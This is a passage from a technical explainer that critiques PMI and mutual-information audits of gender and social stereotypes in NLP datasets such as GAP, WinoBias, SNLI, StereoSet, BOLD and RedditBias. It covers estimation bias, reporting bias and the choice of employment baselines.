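Only an average over feminine pronouns supports the survey's conclusion directly. Even then, "scarcity" is a strong word for 93 co-occurrences where independence predicts 100. A pooled average could reflect a much larger shortage of women, but it could equally reflect a large surplus. With base-2 logarithms, all the splits are slightly closer to even.

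The other published scores help a little in choosing between these readings. They make an average over masculine pronouns look unlikely. The list includes "driver" and "mechanic", which score 1.50 and 1.22, so in an equally weighted average the other fourteen terms would have to average −0.28. Those terms, which include "doctor" and "engineer", would then appear with masculine pronouns about 25% less often than expected, on average. Zhang and colleagues also write that "president", another of the fourteen, appears more often near masculine pronouns.

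An average over feminine pronouns fits their interpretation best. Oddly, though, if they averaged every list this way, male-stereotyped roles and traits would appear with feminine pronouns at least as often as expected, since neither average is negative. They also report that "commander" and "leader" appear more often near masculine pronouns. Both can be true if other words on the role list appear more often near feminine pronouns, but then the list as a whole doesn't follow the stereotype.

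A pooled average can't be positive if the totals are closed and the two pronouns are equally common, yet all three female-stereotyped lists have positive averages. Separate pronoun forms or missing pairs could raise the averages above zero, so the published figures don't show which pronouns Zhang and colleagues used.

### How rare words could produce the same pattern

The averages could also differ without any stereotype, because some lists contain rarer words. If "librarian" appears only with "she", it has no finite score with any other pronoun form, and an audit that skips such pairs inflates the averages of rare words.

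A neutral word that appears once in GAP gets only one score, which is 1.58 if the word appears next to "she" and 1.32 if it appears next to "his". The expected score is 1.50 when the five pronoun forms are weighted by how common they are. A neutral word with hundreds of co-occurrences would score close to zero with every form, and random variation would pull its average slightly below zero, as in the shuffled Wikipedia.

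The female-stereotyped lists include words that are probably rare in Wikipedia, such as "nurturer", "hairdresser" and "empathetic". The male-stereotyped occupations include "director", "president", "manager" and "professor", which are common there. Skipping missing pairs could therefore give the female-stereotyped lists positive averages and the male-stereotyped occupations a slightly negative average, whichever pronouns those words favoured. Skipping pairs can't explain the 170 and 98 co-occurrences with female-stereotyped traits, because those are plain counts.

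### What a recount should report

GAP's data files are public, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, provides code for loading them. The files record each ambiguous pronoun, the two names, the correct answer and the address of the Wikipedia article. Zhang and colleagues say they have released the data, code and results of their survey, which was still a preprint in September 2025. Wang and colleagues' tutorial uses other datasets for its worked examples and gives no new PMI figures for GAP.

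The most useful publication would be a table listing how often each of the 69 terms co-occurs with masculine and with feminine pronouns. Adding up the feminine counts for the sixteen male-stereotyped occupations would show whether feminine pronouns are scarce near them. A total near 600 would support the survey's conclusion, a total near 320 would suggest that it understates the scarcity, and a total near 820 would contradict it. The counts for each term would also show whether one job, such as "director", dominates the total.

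The recount should ignore capitalization and combine "he", "him" and "his" into one count and "she", "her" and "hers" into another. It should specify the counting unit, because Zhang and colleagues define co-occurrence by a window of words in their general method but describe the GAP audit as working sentence by sentence. It should also specify whether it counts every pronoun in a passage or only the ambiguous one. The published 702 is nearly one co-occurrence for every three masculine passages, which seems high for sixteen words. Counting several pronouns per passage would explain it, as would matching parts of longer words, such as "president" in "presidential" or "construction" in "reconstruction".

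The recount should give separate averages for masculine and feminine pronouns, along with the details that any PMI average needs. The confidence intervals should come from resampling whole articles, because one article can supply several passages. The article URLs would also let the auditor separate fictional characters from real people. If the female-stereotyped traits leaned towards "she" mostly because of plot summaries, the result would reflect film and television more than biography.

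The counts would also help an auditor choose a remedy. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding passages about women in leadership and technical work and about men in caregiving, or generating counterfactual versions of existing passages. Kocijan and colleagues warn that swapping genders in GAP would create false statements about historical figures. Their weighting method avoids this because it does not change the text. An auditor could extend it to occupations by giving passages that mention a male-stereotyped job the same total weight for each gender. But if a term appears in only one or two passages, no weighting can balance it, and the auditor would do better to print those passages in full.

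## Audits of other datasets: balanced templates, crowdsourced sentences and web text

GAP is balanced by pronoun but not by the jobs and traits that appear near the pronouns. Some other tests balance those words too. Zhang and colleagues computed PMI and mutual information for several such tests, for sentences written by crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks), and for text from Wikipedia and Reddit. How each dataset was made explains many of its scores.

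### Templates that score zero by design

In a counterbalanced dataset, every term appears equally often with every pronoun. Winogender, which Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, has two templates for each of 60 occupations. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", and the pronoun refers to the paramedic. In the other, it refers to the passenger. Each template comes with three pronouns ("she", "he" and "they") and two descriptions of the second person ("the passenger" and "someone"), which makes 720 sentences. "Paramedic" occurs in 12 of them, four times with each pronoun:

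$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{she},\text{paramedic})=\ln\frac{4/720}{(240/720)(12/720)}=\ln 1=0$$

The score in Winogender is zero only if the auditor adds up the forms of each pronoun, because a template may use "her" or "his" instead of "she" or "he". Winogender is therefore useful for testing a counting program, which has a fault if any pooled score differs from zero.

WinoBias scores zero for the same reason. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), whose paper is also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote its 3,160 sentences about pairs of occupations and gave each sentence a male and a female version. The Equity Evaluation Corpus, a test for software that rates emotion in text, has 8,640 sentences that combine every name or phrase on one list, such as "Amanda" or "my son", with every emotion word on another, such as "angry". Its PMI scores and MI are also about zero.

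HolisticBias consists of template sentences such as "Hi! I'm a Buddhist", which name a group but usually no trait. Zhang and colleagues found no usable co-occurrences in it, so its PMI is undefined rather than zero.

### Whom the pronoun refers to

For WinoBias, Zhang and colleagues propose a role-conditioned PMI, which counts a pronoun and an occupation only when the pronoun refers to that occupation:

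$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\text{role}}(g,t)=\log\frac{P(g\to t)}{P(g)\,P(t)}$$

In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun co-occurs with both jobs but refers only to the physician.

In half of WinoBias, the pronoun matches the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation, and in the other half it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues write that role-conditioned PMI is positive for stereotypical pairs, negative for the others, and zero on average. They give no computed values, and their description doesn't fit the dataset as a whole. Suppose that pronouns refer to "mechanic" 40 times in each half, and take every probability from these links between pronouns and jobs:

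| Part of WinoBias | "he" means the mechanic | "she" means the mechanic | Score with "he" | Score with "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical half | 40 | 0 | 0.69 | −∞ |
| Counter-stereotypical half | 0 | 40 | −∞ | 0.69 |
| Both halves | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Over both halves, every link between "he" and a job is matched by one between "she" and the same job, so every individual score is zero, as well as the average. The measure is useful for a single half. If each sentence in the stereotypical half pairs "mechanic" with "nurse", and the pronoun refers to each job equally often, "he" co-occurs with "nurse" as often as with "mechanic". Ordinary PMI is then zero, although every mechanic is a man and every nurse a woman. Training a model on that half alone would teach it a perfect stereotype that ordinary PMI can't detect.

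A model can treat the sentences differently even if their score is zero. Zhao and colleagues tested three coreference systems of the time, which scored on average 21.1 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on counter-stereotypical ones (in F1, an accuracy measure that runs to 100). They then retrained one of the systems, a neural network, on its original training text plus a gender-swapped copy, using less biased word representations. Its gap on the harder type of sentence fell from 27.2 points to 2.1. The test sentences hadn't changed, so most of the gap must have come from what the system had learned.

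Balanced templates make this inference possible because their wording gives no clue about which gender goes with which job. In Winogender, a system based on hand-written rules gave different answers to 68% of the sentence pairs that differed only in "he" or "she", compared with 28% for a statistical system and 13% for a neural one. Rudinger and colleagues warn that their test can demonstrate bias in a system but can't prove its absence.

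Zhao and colleagues also use "stereotype" loosely in WinoBias. They label each job by the gender of most of its workers, so "salesperson" (48% female) counts as male and "editor" (52% female) as female.

### SNLI: what people add to a caption

The crowdworkers who wrote SNLI had much more freedom. Each saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote a new caption that was definitely true, might be true, or was definitely false. The dataset has about 570,000 pairs, each with an original caption (the premise) and a new sentence (the hypothesis).

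Stereotypes could come from the original captions or from what the crowdworkers added. To isolate the additions, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, counted a co-occurrence only when one word was in the premise (the caption) and the other was in the hypothesis (the crowdworker's sentence), such as "women" in the premise and "gossip" in the hypothesis. According to Rudinger and May's notes to the code, *snli ethics*, the program can also skip hypothesis words that already appear in the premise, so that copied words aren't counted as associations.

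Rudinger and colleagues ranked the hypothesis words by their PMI with words such as "woman" and "men", ignoring pairs with fewer than five co-occurrences. They then ran a likelihood-ratio test on the top words. For each pair of words, the test uses a table of four counts: both words present, only the first, only the second, and neither. It compares each observed count *O* with the count *E* that independence predicts:

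$$G=2\sum O\ln\frac{O}{E}$$

*G* is also 2*N* times the mutual information of the four-cell table, where *N* is the sum of the counts. (The printed paper has sums where its version of the formula needs products, but Rudinger and May confirm that the results use the correct one.)

The researchers also corrected for the huge number of word pairs they could have picked, using the Holm–Bonferroni method, which limits the chance of even one false positive. At a level of 0.01, the smallest p-value must be below 0.01 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest below 0.01 divided by one less than that number, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold.

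An invented example shows how strict this is. Suppose there are a million premise–hypothesis word pairs, "women" appears in 1% of them, and one hypothesis word occurs 20 times, five of them with "women". Independence predicts 0.2 co-occurrences, so the PMI is ln 25 = 3.2. *G* is 23.9, and a value that large would arise by chance about once in a million tests. But with a million candidate pairs, the smallest p-value has to be below one in a hundred million, so the word fails even though it occurs with "women" 25 times as often as expected.

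Many of the real top-five words failed as well:

| Word in the caption | Passed the test | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| woman | hairdresser | fairground, grieving, receptionist, widow |
| women | actresses, husbands, womens, gossip, wemon | none |
| man | none | rock-climbing, videoing, armband, tatooes, gent |
| men | mens | gypsies, supervisors, contractors, cds |

"Hairdresser" and "gossip" are solid evidence of stereotypes about women. "Receptionist" and "supervisors" also fit stereotypes, but the evidence for them is weaker. Some of the words that passed don't reflect stereotypes. "Womens" and the misspelling "wemon" repeat the caption's subject, and "actresses" is female by definition.

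Rudinger and colleagues also ranked the words separately for the three kinds of sentence. From reading the lists, they judged gender stereotypes to be especially strong in the sentences that "might be true", which SNLI labels neutral. They suggest that this instruction invites people to supply missing details from stereotypes. They did not measure the difference, but the lists support their judgement. In the "definitely true" sentences, seven of the top ten words for "women" passed the test, but five of them were words such as "ladies" and "females". In the neutral sentences, eight passed, including "gossip", "gossiping", "husbands" and "bridesmaids". The words for "men" that passed in the neutral sentences included "engineers" and "thieves".

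In the "definitely false" sentences, a high score means that crowdworkers often wrote the word into a statement they knew to be untrue. "Gossip" is in the top ten for "men" in these sentences, though it didn't pass the test. If the association is real, the writers may have been denying that men gossip. Rudinger and colleagues noticed that many people made a caption false by swapping one ethnicity for another, which is why "caucasian" is among the top words for "African American". A PMI score doesn't show whether a word comes from this shortcut or from a belief about the group.

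The test also treats the sentences as independent. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) point out in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* that dataset makers often have a small number of crowdworkers write most of the examples. One prolific writer who keeps reusing a joke could make an association look significant. If the data identify the writers, an auditor can check for this by resampling by writer instead of by sentence.

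Zhang and colleagues also audited SNLI, under the name BiasNLI, but they counted words within five-word windows, so their scores mix the original captions with the additions. They report an MI of 0.3288 without a unit in one place and 0.23 nats in another. The two figures agree if the first is in bits, since 0.3288 bits is 0.228 nats.

### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs: strong scores from a few sentences

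StereoSet asked crowdworkers for stereotypes directly. Given a word such as "girl" or "doctor", they wrote a context and three continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. Zhang and colleagues counted group words and trait words within three words of each other in all the continuations. These pairs scored highest:

| Group word | Trait word | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| muslim | passive | 4.00 |
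| doctor | sad | 3.87 |
| japanese | passive | 3.49 |
| hindu | aggressive | 3.38 |
| engineer | scientist | 3.26 |
| religious | happy | 3.26 |
| teacher | teacher | 3.08 |
| hispanic | nurse | 2.51 |
| artist | creative | 2.50 |
| scientist | engineer | 2.48 |

None of the ten group words is a gender word, although gender words account for more than 87% of co-occurrences. Religion words co-occur with sentiment words, such as "happy" and "sad", only 4 times, compared with 438 times for gender words. If "religious" is on the religion list, its score with "happy" is based on at most four co-occurrences. Zhang and colleagues don't give the count for "muslim" and "passive", but it is probably tiny, because so few religion words appear near any trait. They conclude that religious stereotypes in StereoSet are rare but extreme, but the simpler explanation is that PMI exaggerates the association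 between words that rarely occur together.

Several of the pairs aren't stereotypes either. "Teacher" pairs with itself because it is on both lists, and "engineer" may pair with "scientist" only because people mention the two jobs together. "Muslim" with "passive" could easily come from a sentence that someone wrote to contradict a stereotype, since the count combines StereoSet's stereotypes, their opposites and the unrelated sentences. An audit of StereoSet should score the three separately.

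CrowS-Pairs raises a similar problem, because the sentences in each of its 1,508 pairs are nearly identical except for the group they mention, so a trait in one usually appears in the other. As expected from this design, "confident" has similar scores with "her" (2.09) and "him" (2.01). Zhang and colleagues write that the dataset links male pronouns to "aggression or confidence", but their score for "confident" is slightly higher with "her". "Friendly" also has a high score with "him" (2.71), which doesn't match any familiar stereotype about men.

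The same design probably explains why "atheist" with "lawyer" scores 3.08, while "jewish" with "lawyer" scores 2.38. If a crowdworker wrote a sentence about a Jewish lawyer and replaced "Jewish" with "atheist" for comparison, the higher-scoring pair would come from the comparison sentence. The top ten does include three pairs that fit stereotypes about men: "men" with "aggressive" (2.97), "his" with "successful" (2.28) and "his" with "engineer" (1.99). Zhang and colleagues don't provide the counts or the scores of the matching female words, which a reader would need to judge these pairs.

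They also report a mean PMI of 0.651 over all pairs of group and trait words. Chance alone could make this mean positive if the program skipped the pairs that never occur, so it may not reflect a general tendency towards stereotypes. For example, if 100 co-occurrences are scattered at random over 1,000 equally likely pairs, each pair has an expected count of 0.1, so every pair that occurs has a PMI of at least 2.3.

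The MI figures for CrowS-Pairs are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues give 0.441 bits as an average over separate tables, such as gender words with personality words, but elsewhere they report about 2.1 bits for the dataset. These may be two different quantities. The table for gender and personality has an MI of 1.04 bits, but two gender categories can produce at most one bit. The program must have treated words such as "him" and "his" as separate categories, so part of the score could reflect grammar instead of gender.

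### BOLD and the upward bias of mutual information

BOLD contains 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia, which researchers ask models to complete. Zhang and colleagues searched it for 58 group words and 178 trait words and found an MI of 0.983 bits. They say this confirms entrenched stereotypes, though they consider the amount modest and trace it to a handful of sentences. The ten strongest pairs include "him" with "warrior" and "men" with "builder", and eight of the ten occur four times or fewer. They recognise that PMI inflates such rare pairs, but they don't correct for the fact that small counts inflate MI too.

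The reason is that a sample tends to have lower entropy than its source. Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is and equals −Σ *p* ln *p*. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. If someone tosses it twice and estimates the entropy from the results, half the time the tosses match and the estimate is zero. The other half of the time the estimate is 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35.

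*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the size of this shortfall for larger samples. A category with probability *p* contributes about (1 − *p*)/(2*N*), where *N* is the sample size. The contributions of all *K* categories add up to (*K* − 1)/(2*N*).

MI equals the entropy of the group words plus the entropy of the trait words, minus the entropy of the pairs. The pairs have by far the most categories, so their entropy has the largest shortfall, and subtracting it pushes MI up. For a table with *r* rows and *s* columns, *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) combines the three errors:

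$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{(rs-1)-(r-1)-(s-1)}{2N}=\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2N}\ \text{nats}$$

The four-word example has two rows, four columns and 1,000 co-occurrences, so the bias is 3/2,000, or 0.0015 nats. That is negligible next to its MI of 0.13. For BOLD's lists, the top of the fraction is 57 × 177 = 10,089, and the bias depends heavily on the number of co-occurrences:

| Co-occurrences in BOLD (*N*) | Bias according to the formula |
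|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.3 bits |
| 7,300 | 1.0 bits |
| 23,679 (one per sentence opening) | 0.31 bits |
| 100,000 | 0.07 bits |

If *N* is near 7,300, chance could account for the whole published figure of 0.983 bits. If each sentence opening contributes one co-occurrence, chance would account for about a third of it. Zhang and colleagues don't report *N*, so their figure isn't enough to determine how much stereotype leakage BOLD has.

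The formula is rough for a table this sparse. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) specifies that it assumes every cell has a probability above zero and becomes accurate only as the sample grows. BOLD's lists form 10,324 possible pairs, so with 7,300 co-occurrences at least 3,000 cells would be empty. With 1,000 co-occurrences, the formula gives an impossible result of more than log₂ 58, or 5.9 bits, the maximum MI between these lists.

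*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of neural networks, reports the effect of subtracting this bias anyway. When there was plenty of data for the size of the table, the correction averaged 0.11 bits and made little difference. In sparse tables it averaged 3.7 bits, and some corrected values were as low as −3.2 bits, although true MI can't be negative. Three other standard corrections also failed in sparse tables, but the failure was less obvious.

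A safer method is to shuffle the word pairs. The auditor takes the group words and trait words from all the co-occurrences, pairs them again at random, and recalculates MI. The average over many shuffles is the MI expected from this table if group words and trait words were not associated. BOLD is public, so anyone could run this check and count *N* at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues call BOLD's MI modest compared with the 2.1 bits they give for CrowS-Pairs. But CrowS-Pairs has only about 3,000 sentences, so chance probably inflates its figure more than BOLD's.

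### RedditBias: associations that the search put there

RedditBias has an MI of 1.02 bits, which Zhang and colleagues describe as nearly ten times that of a Wikipedia baseline. They computed it from 9,496 co-occurrences in the part of the dataset that contains short phrases. If that number counts every occurrence and not just the different pairs, it is *N*, but the lengths of the word lists are unknown. With 50 group words and 275 trait words, for example, the formula would attribute all 1.02 bits to chance, and with shorter lists it would attribute less.

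RedditBias contains only comments that matched a search for a listed group together with a listed negative attribute, so even a perfectly estimated MI wouldn't show how people on Reddit usually write. If the searches paired different attributes with different groups, MI will be high regardless of how people write on the rest of the site. The strongest pairs, "mother" with "overprotective" and "mother" with "overbearing", both score about 6.45, which confirms that the search returned comments matching its terms.

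About a third of the phrases are labelled "not biased", but a plain co-occurrence count still includes them. A comment that objects to calling mothers overbearing therefore adds as much to the score as one that calls them overbearing. To find out whether Reddit users apply the word more to mothers than to fathers, an auditor would have to count both uses in a random sample of comments.

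## What co-occurrence does not show: reference, reporting habits and labour-market facts

Suppose "engineer" leans towards "he" in a large corpus, with pronoun forms pooled and a narrow confidence interval. The two words appear together more often than independence predicts, but the text may not stereotype engineers. "He" may refer to someone else in the sentence, or the text may be arguing about the stereotype itself. The association could also come from the subjects the corpus covers, or from an accurate description of who does the job.

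### The pronoun refers to someone else

"She married an engineer and moved to Leeds" pairs "she" with "engineer", although nothing suggests that she is one. In the four-word example, nine out of ten co-occurrences of "engineer" are with "he", and the difference score is −1.79. Suppose the pronoun referred to the engineer in all of these, and we added an equal number in which it referred to someone else, with the table's 60 to 40 split between "he" and "she". "He" would then have 75% of the total, and the score would move closer to zero, to −0.69.

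If the bystanders are mostly wives and husbands, the error can reverse the direction of the score. With nine women for every man among them, "he" and "she" would each account for half of the co-occurrences, and "engineer" would score 0.41, a female lean.

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models for stories about workers in 106 occupations. They identified the main character's gender from the character's name instead of pronouns, because "he" or "she" might refer to someone else. The name gave the right gender in 98.77% of the 3,000 stories they checked by hand. This method works when each text has one known protagonist, which is rarely true of web pages or news.

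Role-conditioned PMI, which counts only pronouns that refer to the job-holder, works well if people have labelled the references, but labels from software are riskier. The coreference systems that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2018 were much more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on others, so an auditor who used such a system to choose which pronouns to count could introduce stereotypes that the text doesn't contain.

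### The sentence rejects the stereotype

A sentence written to criticise the stereotype that engineers are men can weaken or strengthen the male lean in the counts, depending on the gender of the person objecting or being criticised. "She was tired of hearing that engineers are men" weakens the lean because it pairs "she" with "engineers", while "He wrongly assumed that all engineers are men" strengthens it.

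Programs that collect facts from text have a similar problem. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes one that learned 126 times that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, and 327 times that the Earth may revolve around the Sun. Some such errors could come from sentences that deny the claim.

Discussion of stereotypes is common on social media. In *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, Ju, Ulrich and Williams read 80 Reddit comments, 20 for each of four phrases:

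| Phrase | Discusses gender balance in jobs | Contains offensive content |
|---|---|---|
| female carpenter | 80% | 50% |
| male carpenter | 30% | 40% |
| female nurse | 70% | 70% |
| male nurse | 60% | 60% |

The samples are tiny, but they show how much a count can mix together.

An auditor can read a random sample of the matches to estimate how many refer to someone else or reject the stereotype. If 30 out of 100 do, the true proportion probably lies between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to decide whether the score needs a warning.

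### The topic drives the pairing

"He was a strong contender in a competitive league" contains two words from the male-stereotyped trait list that Zhang and colleagues used for GAP, but the sentence is about sport. If a corpus has many articles about male athletes, "competitive" will lean towards "he" even if writers use it just as readily for female athletes. An invented corpus shows how:

| Topic | "he" contexts | with "competitive" | "she" contexts | with "competitive" | Difference score |
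|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 0 |
| Arts | 2,000 | 10 (0.5%) | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Both | 10,000 | 170 (1.7%) | 5,000 | 40 (0.8%) | −0.75 |

Neither topic has any lean, but the combined corpus has a strong one. Calculating the score within each topic, and then averaging, removes it.

Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, found this problem in earlier studies of Wikipedia, where the words most associated with men included "footballer", "baseball" and "league". They point out that Wikipedia has more articles about male footballers than female ones, not that editors leave out women's football careers.

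To control for this, they gathered 444,045 biographies of living people and matched each woman's article with a man's article in similar Wikipedia categories. Rare categories such as "American short story writers" had more weight in the matching than broad ones such as "Living people". The words most associated with men included "season", "League" and "club" before matching, but "himself", "wife" and "Men" replaced them afterwards. "Actress" was no longer among the words most associated with women.

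Matching suits trait and role words better than occupations. If every female engineer is matched with a male engineer, "engineer" can't lean towards either gender, whatever the full corpus looks like. For occupations, an auditor can instead report separate scores for sport, fiction, news and other genres. The combined score is still worth reporting because it describes the text that people read and models process, but it shouldn't be taken as evidence of how writers portray men and women in the same field.

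### Reporting bias

People write about what is interesting, which is often what is unusual. Reporting bias is Gordon and Van Durme's term for the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times, and "was late" appears 15 times as often as "was on time".

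Travel gives a more exact comparison because official accident figures exist. In 2006, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes. The web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, or about 7,300 times per plane crash and fewer than three times per motorcycle crash.

Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people leave out what their readers already expect, so they mention "a blue pencil" but not "a yellow pencil". People also report important events, such as deaths in a forest fire, even when they aren't surprising. Gordon and Van Durme expect this reporting bias to vary by genre.

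If the pencil example carries over to jobs, people should write "female carpenter" and "male nurse" but leave out the gender of a male carpenter or a female nurse. A corpus could then pair "female" with "carpenter" because women in the trade are rare, and a naive reader of the PMI score would conclude that they are common.

### Female carpenters and male nurses

Ju, Ulrich and Williams tested this idea on 118.8 billion words of Reddit comments and 3 billion words of English Wikipedia. For 37 job words, they used grammatical analysis to find cases where a word such as "male" or "female" directly modified the job word. They compared the results with the share of women in each job in US labour statistics for 2023.

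They first asked whether mentioning gender is related to the worker's gender at all. For each job *j*, they calculated the mutual information between gender (*G*) and whether the text mentions it (*M*):

$$\mathrm{MI}(G;M\mid J=j)=\sum_{g,m}P(g,m\mid j)\log_2\frac{P(g,m\mid j)}{P(g\mid j)\,P(m\mid j)}$$

The measure is zero if writers mention the gender of men and women in that job at the same rate. When a text says only "the carpenter", the phrase doesn't reveal the carpenter's gender, so Ju and colleagues assumed that the people in the text have the same mix of jobs and genders as the American workforce. On Reddit, the results ranged from 0.000004 bits for "cleaner" to 0.12 bits for "hairdresser", which they take as evidence of a relationship between a worker's gender and whether writers mention it.

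That evidence is weaker than it looks, because estimated mutual information is almost never exactly zero. The assumption about the workforce is also doubtful. "Editor" has the highest value on Wikipedia, where editors may well be mentioned far more often than their numbers in the workforce would suggest. Ju and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the occupation "author".

The main finding of one study of 37 jobs is that Reddit users mention gender more often for jobs that more women do. The correlation between women's share of a job and the rate of gender mentions was 0.51 (0.50 for mentions of "female" alone and 0.45 for "male" alone). The proposed explanation is that people think of jobs dominated by women as more gendered, so they mention gender more often whichever gender the worker is. On Wikipedia, no correlation exceeded 0.20. With so few jobs, the 95% intervals are about 0.22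 to 0.72 for the 0.51 and −0.13 to 0.49 for the 0.20, so the true correlations on the two sites may not differ.

Data from Reddit and Wikipedia gave little support to the blue-banana hypothesis, named after the tendency to mention a banana's colour when it is blue but not when it is yellow. How often gender was mentioned for a job had almost no correlation with how uneven the job's gender split was, measured from 0 for an even split to 1 for a single gender (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia).

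However, this test measures whether lopsided jobs attract more gender words in total, not which gender people mention. The counts that Ju and colleagues publish make it possible to check the second point, although they don't draw the following conclusion themselves. The last column is the difference score for "female" minus "male", with totals taken over all 37 jobs:

| Job | Women in the US workforce | "female" on Reddit | "male" on Reddit | Difference score |
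|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 29% | 9,846 | 4,397 | 0.76 |
| driver | 22% | 31,213 | 15,025 | 0.69 |
| teacher | 73% | 43,351 | 49,877 | −0.18 |
| carpenter | 3.5% | 315 | 454 | −0.41 |
| nurse | 88% | 11,889 | 24,441 | −0.76 |

On Reddit, "nurse" is more strongly associated with "male" than "carpenter" is. In 35 of the 37 jobs, the less common gender has a larger share of the mentions than of the workers (the exceptions are "writer" and "janitor"). Jobs dominated by women shift towards "male" and the others towards "female", so a general tendency to talk more about men can't alone explain the pattern. People seem to point out the unexpected gender, even if lopsided jobs don't attract more gender words overall. The comparison assumes that the workers discussed on Reddit resemble the American workforce, and "female driver" often means any woman driving a car, not just one who drives for a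 living.

Wikipedia writers generally specify gender more often for women than for men. Across the 37 jobs, "female" appears 14,180 times and "male" 5,193 times, although "he" is more than three times as common as "she" in the encyclopedia. "Female" accounts for 91% of the gendered mentions of CEOs.

This habit affects pronouns less. A writer can leave out "female" before "carpenter", but anyone who refers to the carpenter again will usually need "he" or "she". This is a good reason to keep "male" and "female" out of the pronoun lists, or at least to score them separately. Counting only pronouns still doesn't remove all reporting bias, because writers choose whom to write about. A newspaper that profiles the only woman on a building site may use "she" twenty times in one article.

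### Independence, equal shares or employment

Even if every pronoun referred to the right person, the score would depend on what the auditor expected to find. The difference score compares a term's split between "she" and "he" with the overall split in the table. The same formula works with any other expected share of women, *b*:

$$\text{score}(t)=\log\frac{\text{count}(\text{she},t)}{\text{count}(\text{he},t)}-\log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

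Setting *b* to 40%, the share of "she" in the four-word example, gives the ordinary difference score. Setting it to 50% tests for equal representation, and setting it to the real share of women in the job tests for accuracy. Here are the results for three of the words, using the employment figures from Ju and colleagues:

| Term | Share of "she" | Women in the job | Score against independence | Score against equal shares | Score against employment |
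|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| manager | 40% | 40.5% | 0 | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| nurse | 80% | 88.1% | 1.79 | 1.39 | −0.61 |
| teacher | 60% | 73.3% | 0.81 | 0.41 | −0.60 |

"Nurse" leans strongly female when the baseline is independence or equal shares, but it leans male when the baseline is employment, because the invented corpus has a higher proportion of male nurses than the American workforce. The right baseline depends on the question. Independence is the natural choice for finding out which jobs a corpus associates with each gender. Equal shares suit a publisher who wants children's books to include as many female managers as male ones. Employment is the right baseline for a claim that a corpus exaggerates real gender differences in jobs.

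Employment figures depend on how occupations are grouped. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image generators, compared pictures of cleaners with a workforce that was 46% female. That figure combines janitors and building cleaners, who are about 29% female, with maids and housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89% female. A corpus where 46% of cleaners were women would score 0 against the combined figure, 0.74 against the figure for janitors and −2.25 against the figure for maids. The image generators showed so few women (8% to 20%) that women were underrepresented against all three figures, but text corpora are often less extreme, so the choice of figure can change the direction of the result.

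Labour-market figures also need to match the text in time and place. Wikipedia describes people from many countries and centuries, so the American workforce of 2023 is a poor baseline for its biographies.

### What a correlation with employment can show

Several studies test PMI by checking whether it tracks real differences between jobs. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* computed difference scores from the 2014 English Wikipedia and from 2.4 billion words of film and television subtitles. It compared them with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015, and did the same for two embedding methods, GloVe and skip-gram. The weighted correlations give less influence to imprecise scores:

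| Corpus | Correlation | PMI | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Unweighted | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia | Weighted | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Subtitles | Unweighted | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Subtitles | Weighted | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

PMI does about as well as the embeddings on Wikipedia and somewhat worse than skip-gram on subtitles. The study was meant only to show that the simple measure gives comparable results, and the table supports that.

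These results are good evidence that PMI measures something real. Misread references, denials and topic effects add errors, but not enough to hide it. Androgynous first names support the same conclusion, since their scores on subtitles, as on Wikipedia, correlated closely (0.80) with the share of women among people with each name. Rudinger and colleagues also found that gender statistics drawn from text correlate with employment figures.

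The correlation between PMI scores and employment makes it hard to say that PMI measures stereotypes, because a high score for "nurse" may show only that most nurses are women. Word lists don't help to separate stereotypes from employment, since the two largely agree. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), the "stereotypically male" professions averaged 81.1% men in US data and the "stereotypically female" ones 17.0%. WinoBias defines its stereotypes by employment figures.

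A correlation also can't distinguish a corpus that matches employment from one that exaggerates its gender imbalances. In a corpus whose pronouns match employment exactly, 88% of nurses and 40.5% of managers would be women. In a second corpus, where every log ratio of women to men is twice as large, the shares would be 98% and 32%. The log ratios in both corpora would have a correlation of 1 with the log ratios in the workforce.

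The slope of the relationship does distinguish them, since it is 1 in the accurate corpus and 2 in the exaggerated one. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) uses this idea to audit the fictional people that language models invent for 41 occupations. It separates a uniform shift, which makes a group more or less common in every job, from a slope, which shows whether the models exaggerate the differences between jobs. Overall, the models produced too few women in jobs dominated by men and too many in jobs dominated by women. An auditor could fit the same kind of line to pronoun counts in a corpus, although noisy counts and pronouns that refer to bystanders would tend to flatten the slope and hide some of the exaggeration.

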